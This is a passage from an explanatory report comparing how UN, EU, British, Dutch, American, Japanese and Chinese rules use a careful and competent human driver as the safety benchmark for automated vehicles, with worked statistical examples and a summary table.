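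- Anyone using data on a population of drivers should select, process and interpret it appropriately.

The May proposal already allowed both approaches. The July text makes it harder for an authority to insist on one of them, for instance by rejecting a safety case just because it has no reference driver.

The two approaches can find different faults. A simulation that starts the car and the reference driver from the same position won't penalise tailgating. An assessment of everyday behaviour will, but it may miss a car that reacts too late when someone cuts in. A manufacturer would be more likely to find both problems if it used both approaches, although the guidance doesn't require it to.

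The advice about data is sensible because the choice of drivers, labels and loss function can substantially change a fitted rule. Interpretation matters too, because a manufacturer that called the median headway in a dataset careful would be assuming that people should drive the way they typically do.

But "appropriate" doesn't specify which drivers an authority should accept. Two manufacturers could defend their choices in good faith and still end up with very different standards for a careful driver.

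National differences raise a similar difficulty. A careful driver has to allow for much faster traffic on a German motorway with no speed limit than in a country with a strict one. But a manufacturer shouldn't be able to copy a short following distance just because drivers in a particular country usually keep one.

The version sent to the September session under its official number did not include the British proposal. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), that version dated from a workshop that ended on 1 May. The drafters had since dealt with nearly 60 change requests, most of them at a meeting in Brussels in July. They put the approved changes, presumably including the one on the human driver, into a revised text, which they also gave to the September session.

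The session sent the revised text to the forum. It appeared on 13 November as UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), for discussion the following week. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, so Regulation 185 may take effect more than a month before the guidance is final. Some countries had wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others worried that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

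### Two human benchmarks in EU law

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which contains the turning and merging limits, also sets an overall safety standard. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

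This definition specifies the type of service and the operating conditions, so an automated shuttle bus has to match ordinary buses in similar conditions. But it refers only to a "manually driven vehicle" and does not say how well the human must drive.

A different paragraph refers to the careful driver. It requires the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data where they exist, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the art in technology.

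These can give very different limits. Suppose human drivers on a shuttle's route have 4 injury crashes per million kilometres. If careful driving lowers that rate as much as Goodall's "model driving" lowered crashes in general, careful drivers would have about 2.7. If the best existing automated fleet has 82% fewer than average, as Waymo reports for its own cars, it would have about 0.7. Because the regulation doesn't rank these figures, a manufacturer could consider all three and still choose 2.7, or something close to 4.

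A footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing an ADS to market, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. For comparison, the 2018 American traffic death rate would be about 3.4 per ten million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph.

A manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show, by the rule of three, that it had met this figure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running twelve hours a day would take nearly seven years to do that. The figure is more useful as an overall limit that engineers can divide among hazards, such as missed pedestrians or failed brakes, so that they can test each one against its share. The results add up to the total risk only if the engineers haven't left out a hazard.

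The manufacturer also has to report the uncertainty of its validation results and declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The authority then assesses the evidence. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a guide to the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024). The guide can encourage authorities to interpret the criteria consistently, but it can't make an indicative figure a legal limit.

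Because the definition concerns overall risk, it could by itself allow fewer passenger deaths to offset more pedestrian deaths. Other parts of the regulation restrict this. The system may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside, and its emergency manoeuvres should take account of how vulnerable other road users are. But these rules govern how the car behaves in an emergency, so they don't rule out that trade-off in the overall figures.

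The standard will soon apply to more vehicles. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer could get approved, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. Larger fleets will produce evidence faster, but an error in the original safety case will affect more people before anyone notices it.

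### Examiner-level driving in the Netherlands

The Dutch approval authority, RDW, has been considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane-keeping systems. According to the British consultation, this driver is as proficient as someone who qualifies to begin training as an examiner at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the car's driving with that standard in several categories drawn from rules for human drivers.

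This sets the standard well above the average driver without requiring anyone to calculate a crash rate. Driving examiners already have the skills to apply it, because they are used to judging whether someone has left enough room or noticed a hazard in time. They can mark down a car for hesitating as well as for taking risks. One participant in the British workshops similarly proposed the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

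A drive with an examiner can miss rare faults. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, a ten-hour assessment has about a 1% chance of catching it. An assessment can miss rare faults in human candidates too, but examiners can assume that a person who handles ordinary traffic well has some general understanding of the road. They have less reason to assume this of software. Autoware, for example, passed its cut-in tests but failed most of the others.

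Examiner-level skill also doesn't guarantee constant care. A person can drive well for an hour because an examiner is watching, then look at a phone on the way home. An automated car doesn't have that weakness, but it may drive well until it meets a kind of roadworks its developers didn't anticipate. RDW's definition therefore seems better suited to judging everyday driving than to replacing the rest of a safety case.

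### What flexibility leaves to each authority

A flexible standard can cover a robotaxi, a lorry and a shuttle bus without a separate model driver for each. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the rules' technological neutrality and thought they would prevent the fragmented approaches that had confused developers and created extra work. Flexibility also lets manufacturers use a better reference driver than the CCDM, if researchers build one, without waiting for governments to amend a treaty regulation.

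Neutrality may matter more as the software changes. Japan has asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers can't easily trace why such a model acted as it did, but they can still compare its actions with what a careful driver would have done. Japan also warned that the model's behaviour can be hard to reproduce, so an assessor might have to run the same cut-in many times and decide how many failures a careful driver would be allowed.

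The drawback is that the regulation leaves each approval authority to judge whether the manufacturer's imaginary driver is careful enough, whether the data describe the right people and roads, and whether good average performance can make up for a serious failure. The text also has gaps. In a September 2026 paper listed by UNECE, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching instructions for assessing them, and some instructions had no matching requirement.

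These judgements also apply abroad, because members of the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether an authority that receives an approval would need the expertise listed in Regulation 185, the United Kingdom replied that only the authority granting it would. Small countries therefore do not have to hire specialists to repeat a long assessment. But a manufacturer could look for the authority most likely to accept its version of a careful driver, and other countries might have nobody qualified to question the result.

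The UN working party has set up workshops where authorities can compare how they apply the rules, and these can run until November 2028. A second group, due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to draft amendments. Its topics include leading measures of safety, which could eventually give authorities more shared numbers.

In the meantime, authorities could ask for results against more than one benchmark. If a car matches both the CCDM and the FSM in avoiding cut-in crashes, it matters much less which model the manufacturer prefers. If it matches only the slower model, the authority can identify the cases where the choice of model determines whether the car passes, and examine them before granting an approval that other countries will accept.

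## The human benchmark in British, American and Asian rules

A driverless car with UN approval will still need authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport before it can use British roads, under principles based on careful and competent human drivers. American federal law has no such benchmark, while Japan and China are closer to the UN's approach.

### What the British Act requires

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally with nobody watching the road. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways but not for towns.

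The term "acceptably safe" is vague, so Parliament required the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second. Suppose careful drivers have a third fewer crashes per mile than average, and a fleet of automated taxis matches them. If the taxis drive six empty miles for every ten with a passenger, each ten-mile trip that someone used to drive becomes 16 miles of traffic. Crashes then rise by about 7% (0.67 × 1.6 = 1.07). The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) raised this problem with the government and wants an extra principle on the traffic that automated cars create, because tests of individual cars can't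 detect it.

The Act is stricter about individual mistakes. A single traffic infraction gives the Secretary of State grounds to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Secretary of State can also suspend it while investigating a suspected infraction. A fleet that drove in a motorway lane closed by red crosses could therefore lose its authorisation without hitting anything, however often human drivers do the same.

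### Why the government chose careful and competent

The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving. In a consultation that opened in June 2026, the government proposed to set the standard at "equivalent" to such driving and call it a minimum.

It gave four main reasons. Careful and competent drivers are already safer than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and people who tried to describe one mostly listed things that careful and competent drivers already do. The UN rules also use the careful driver as their standard, so a stricter British test would add requirements that manufacturers don't face elsewhere. Those requirements would probably delay the introduction of cars that might save lives.

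The second reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody has properly defined careful and competent driving either. A government could define a higher standard with a number, such as half the injury crashes of careful drivers, but this government also decided against using numbers. The argument about delay is stronger, but it depends on how much longer a stricter test would take, which the consultation doesn't estimate.

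The government cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that making automated cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

### Ten principles about behaviour

The draft statement has ten principles. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
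4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

Most of these describe how a car drives. The government chose behaviours partly because people found them easier to discuss than crash rates, in its workshops and in the 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Assessors can also check behaviour before a car goes on sale. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated cars and intend to use it first for commercial pilots.

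Behaviours are also useful after a crash. An investigator can check whether the car detected the hazard and slowed in time, and use the finding to decide on a penalty.

The government assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That would be true if assessors could observe every relevant behaviour, but they see only a sample, which can miss rare faults. The annual monitoring required by the Act is the main check on this assumption.

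### The case for and against a number

Some people asked the government for a numerical target. It considered requiring automated vehicles to have X% fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform similarly to the safest Y% of human drivers, but rejected both options for now.

One reason was that British fleets will be too small to produce enough data in the short to medium term. This is clearly right for deaths. Britain had 1,624 road deaths in 2023 and roughly 330 billion miles of traffic, or one death per 200 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 610 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A pilot with 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about 165 years to cover that distance.

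For injury crashes, a small pilot could show that a very good system was better than human drivers, but not that a slightly better one was. Based on the distances that Scanlon and colleagues calculated from American injury rates, the same pilot would probably need about a year to show a difference if it had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, about four years if it had 50% fewer, and about 18 years if it had 25% fewer. These times would probably be longer on Britain's safer roads.

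The government also worried about the crash figures for human drivers. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which hardly affect national trends but make local comparisons unreliable. If people in one city have 10 injury crashes per 10 million miles but the police record only 8, an automated fleet with 9 over the same distance would look 12.5% more dangerous than human drivers when it was actually 10% safer.

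Finally, crash figures arrive too late. The Secretary of State has to decide whether to authorise a car before it has driven many miles without a human, so nobody can know by then whether it will meet the target.

This last point rules out a crash target as a condition for getting an authorisation, but not for keeping one. The Act already allows ongoing requirements on companies and data-sharing rules. A regulator could require a company to show, by the time its fleet had driven 50 million miles, that the fleet injured fewer people than human drivers did on similar roads. If the company couldn't, the regulator could stop the fleet from expanding.

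Several organisations want something more measurable. ITS UK (2025), which represents the transport technology industry, asked for comparisons with top human drivers on reaction time and hazard response, and for a quantitative risk profile. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, wants data to guide safety evaluation at every stage. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, the motorcycle industry's trade body, MCIA, calls for measurable reductions in the risk to vulnerable road users, "not just parity with human drivers".

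A target could be based on reaction time instead of crashes. The government's summary of the earlier responses includes a suggestion that automated cars should react in less than 1.6 seconds, which British courts reportedly accept as a reasonable time for a person. Assessors could measure this before authorisation, but reacting quickly is only one part of safe driving.

A fixed crash target would also go out of date. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a fleet that was 50% safer than human drivers in 2022 to 2024 and never improved would have about 43% more deaths and serious injuries per mile than the 2035 average. Parliament would therefore do better to require a comparison with current human drivers than to write a fixed rate into law.

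The case for a numerical safety standard seems weak at authorisation but fairly strong afterwards. Without one, the government will have to decide each year whether the fleet is as safe as careful drivers, and companies won't know in advance what result would count against them.

### Which recordings could satisfy principle 10

Under Principle 10, human driving data used to judge whether a car is safe should come from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also be "sufficiently representative" of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

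The British standard excludes the most common kind of baseline. Waymo's injury comparison uses all human drivers, including drunk ones, so the same comparison with British drivers wouldn't meet the standard. In Goodall's figures from the SHRP 2 recordings, restricting the comparison to model driving lowered the human crash rate from 20.2 to 13.5 per million miles. A fleet with 16 crashes per million miles would therefore be safer than the average for all driving but less safe than model driving.

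No well-known source meets every part of the principle.

| Source | British roads | Shows impairment or distraction | Shows rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 | No | Yes, from video of the driver | Partly |
| highD | No | No | Partly |
| British police crash records | Yes | Only for drivers who crashed | Only for drivers who crashed |
| Insurers' telematics boxes | Yes | Phone use at most | Mainly speeding |
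| European studies that included British drivers | For part of the sample | Partly, depending on the study | Partly |

An analyst could use police records to remove crashes involving drink, drugs or distraction, which officers often note. But the analyst would also have to remove the miles that people drove while drunk or distracted, and the records don't include those. Leaving those miles in would make careful drivers look safer than they are.

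The last row is the closest match. The i-DREAMS project, for example, recorded some drivers in Britain, but filtering for model driving would leave a small sample. If British drivers resembled those in SHRP 2, 1,000 hours of recordings would include about 187 hours of model driving, or about 5,600 miles at 30 mph. That is enough to study following distances, but the expected number of crashes would probably be less than 0.1.

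The principle also doesn't specify whether to select attentive drivers or attentive moments of driving. Almost everyone is distracted at times, but a benchmark built only from attentive moments would be a composite of many people. The word "sufficiently" seems to leave this choice to the manufacturer and the assessor.

The requirement to "follow traffic rules" creates a different problem. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least a two-second gap on fast roads. If an analyst treats that advice as a rule and removes everyone who follows more closely, the remaining recordings will show only that careful drivers leave at least two seconds, which the Code already advises. If the analyst ignores the advice, sober and attentive tailgaters stay in the sample.

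Principle 10 is a good way to reject poor data, such as German motorway recordings used to justify following distances in Leeds. It can't establish how safe careful British drivers are, because that would require new recordings. In the earlier call for evidence, one respondent doubted whether anyone could identify careful and competent drivers for a comparison.

### Objections to the standard

Many objections are that the standard is too low. Some people told the government that "careful and competent" isn't a high standard even for humans, and that adopting it suggests ministers accept the present number of deaths. Others thought machines that never get tired should do better. CIHT disagreed with the proposed standard and wants a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries. It also wants principle 7 to require cars to prioritise vulnerable people instead of being "considerate" around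 them.

An earlier consultation had a similar result. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% didn't. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others worried that automated cars couldn't meet this one or that it wouldn't reduce collisions. PACTS (2024), a road safety council that advises Parliament, said the Act "sets a high bar".

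They may disagree partly because they imagine different drivers, as people in the government's workshops did. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who ran the workshops, noted that earlier research had found no clear definition or shared understanding of the benchmark.

The phrase's legal history doesn't make it much clearer. British law uses it to define careless and dangerous driving, and Cycling UK (2022) feared that using it for automated cars would repeat the inconsistencies in those cases. A court can decide whether one driver overtook a cyclist too closely without defining careful driving in general. But a manufacturer needs to know the acceptable distance before writing the software, and the car will then apply that distance thousands of times a day.

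One respondent to the call for evidence proposed the "speed, space, surprise, consequence" model to make the standard more precise. Its measurable criteria include how a car adjusts its speed and allows for the consequences of a mistake. Industry representatives generally preferred to rely on the UN safety case, and some thought a separate comparison with human drivers was unnecessary.

### After the British consultation

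The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

The ten principles are still a draft. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association (BIBA, 2026). Both Houses must approve it before the Secretary of State can authorise any vehicle under the Act. Later revisions will be easier, because they take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A government with enough data could use this route to add a numerical target.

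The rest of the British system should be ready in the second half of 2027. Companies can run pilots before then under other permissions, so driverless cars may carry passengers in Britain before the benchmark has legal force. Local decisions matter too. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats reducing road danger as one of the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London.

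### No federal benchmark in the United States

No American federal rule requires an ADS to drive as well as a human. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether software can merge or give way. If an automated car meets these standards, a company can put it on the market without showing the federal government how well it drives.

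The UN rules could change this. In January 2026 NHTSA gave the public 30 days to comment on the draft. It asked whether the requirements were technically feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with American standards, how they would affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. It didn't ask specifically about the human driver.

Adopting the careful driver as a binding federal standard would be difficult because American law requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". In a 1972 case brought by Chrysler, a federal appeals court took this to mean that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that compliance must depend on instruments instead of opinions. A standard requiring a car to brake at least as early as a specified driver model in 500 specified cut-ins might meet those requirements, but one requiring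 it to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human probably wouldn't.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments until 31 July 2027, unless it extends the period. It plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and then combine them. Possible topics include safety cases, construction zones, traffic laws that differ between states, and "behavioral competencies". A chapter on behavioral competencies would be a natural place to describe good driving, but companies would not have to follow it.

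Congress could make some of this compulsory. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to prepare a safety case, which would bring American law closer to the UN's method. The requirement wouldn't necessarily settle how safe a car has to be, because developers would still need to know what standard the safety case must meet.

### How defect law judges an automated car

Federal law still allows NHTSA to act against a dangerous ADS. A manufacturer has to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the law defines safety as protection from an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, including risks from a vehicle's design or performance. NHTSA can investigate after crashes or complaints, and order a recall if the manufacturer won't start one.

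A defect case depends on whether a particular failure is dangerous and common enough to need fixing, and doesn't require comparing the whole fleet with human drivers. In October 2023, for example, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. The fleet's overall crash rate was irrelevant to whether that response was safe, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

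Waymo's failures to stop for school buses show why the choice of test matters. American school transport officials estimate from a survey of bus drivers that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a year, so Waymo might be able to argue that its cars did this less often than people. That argument would do little to help Waymo in a defect case, because the software keeps making a dangerous mistake that the company can correct.

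This approach works well for specific faults and avoids having to choose a human driver as the benchmark. But it mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and can't establish whether a new system is good enough to start operating. A fleet could also be slightly worse than human drivers in many ordinary situations without any single fault that stood out as a defect.

### California's permits

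States decide who may drive on their roads, and California requires permits for testing and for public use. To get a permit for public use, a company must certify that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict the permit if it decides the cars are unsafe, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. Neither step depends on a human crash rate. A separate state commission regulates paid passenger services.

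Revised rules the department drafted in 2025 would add a safety case and minimum test distances. A company would have to test cars for at least 50,000 miles, and heavy lorries for at least 500,000, before moving to the next stage. Driving these distances can reveal obvious faults but can't show that a car drives as safely as a person. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. On ordinary American streets, about four vehicles per million miles are in a police-recorded crash.

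Since July 2026, state law has also let police officers issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers had no driver to ticket. The notices could become a useful leading measure, although officers see only a small share of what the cars do.

### Foreseeable and preventable crashes in Japan

Japan's transport ministry published safety guidelines for automated vehicles in 2018. Under these guidelines, an automated car should not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury or death within its operational design domain. The UN later used the same idea in Regulation 157, which Japan applies.

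The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) developed a framework that turns the two adjectives into tests. Engineers use recorded traffic to decide what is foreseeable and a model of a careful driver to decide what is preventable:

1. They divide traffic into basic situations, such as a cut-in or the car ahead braking.
2. For each one, they measure speeds, gaps and sideways movements in the recordings.
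3. They fit statistical distributions to these measurements and choose how rare a combination can be before they stop treating it as foreseeable.
4. They simulate the foreseeable combinations with the driver model. The ADS has to avoid every crash that the model avoids.

The CCDM, which Japan proposed for Regulation 157, is a driver model of this kind. The test doesn't cover cut-ins so extreme that they fall outside the chosen range.

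The choice of foreseeable range matters a lot for a large fleet. Suppose its cars meet a million cut-ins a year. About 1,000 of them will fall outside a range that covers 99.9% of cut-ins, and about 100 will fall outside one that covers 99.99%. Recordings can show how common a cut-in is, but somebody has to choose the percentage. Recordings are also least reliable for extreme cut-ins, because the analyst has few examples of them.

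This method uses recordings of human drivers, including bad ones, to identify what an automated car may have to deal with. It judges the car's response against a different, more careful driver, so a reckless cut-in in the recordings makes the test harder without lowering the standard. Other rules often mix up these two uses of human data.

JAMA's framework also covers disturbances to the sensors, such as glare or heavy rain, and to the vehicle's movement, such as a crosswind, but it is less convincing for these than for problems that come from traffic. A human driver is a poor comparison for the sensors, because radar can detect objects through fog that blinds a person, but miss something a person would spot at once.

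### China's national standard

China marks its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. Its 2024 general technical requirements for automated driving systems, GB/T 44721, are only recommended.

China's industry ministry has also been preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. The draft it released for comment in early 2026 reportedly requires the systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and combines a safety case with tests in simulators, on tracks and on roads. That would bring China's rules close to the UN's, although China doesn't belong to the 1958 treaty and approves vehicles itself.

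A manufacturer in China, like one in Britain, would have to decide which recordings represent a careful driver. The Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study shows how 60 people drove in one city. It would be a better starting point for Chinese roads than SHRP 2 or highD, but the researchers didn't choose those people for their careful driving.

### The rules side by side

The table includes the UN and EU rules for comparison.

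| Jurisdiction | Comparison driver | Evidence asked for | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Competent and careful driver | Safety case, audit of the company, tests, monitoring after approval | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | Manually driven vehicles in comparable services, with careful driving also taken into account | Acceptance criteria, test and validation results | In force |
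| Great Britain | Careful and competent driver | Behaviour before authorisation, with human data from comparable places and drivers; annual monitoring afterwards | Act passed in 2024; safety principles still a draft |
| United States (federal) | None | Company's own certification that the vehicle meets ordinary standards; crash reports | Defect law is binding; ADS guidance is voluntary |
| California | None | Company's own testing and certification | Permits are compulsory |
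| Japan | Competent and careful driver | Simulations and tests of foreseeable situations | Regulation 157 is binding; the 2018 guidelines and JAMA's framework aren't |
| China | Competent and careful driver, reportedly, in the draft mandatory standard | Safety case; simulator, track and road tests | 2024 standard is recommended; draft mandatory standard released in early 2026 |
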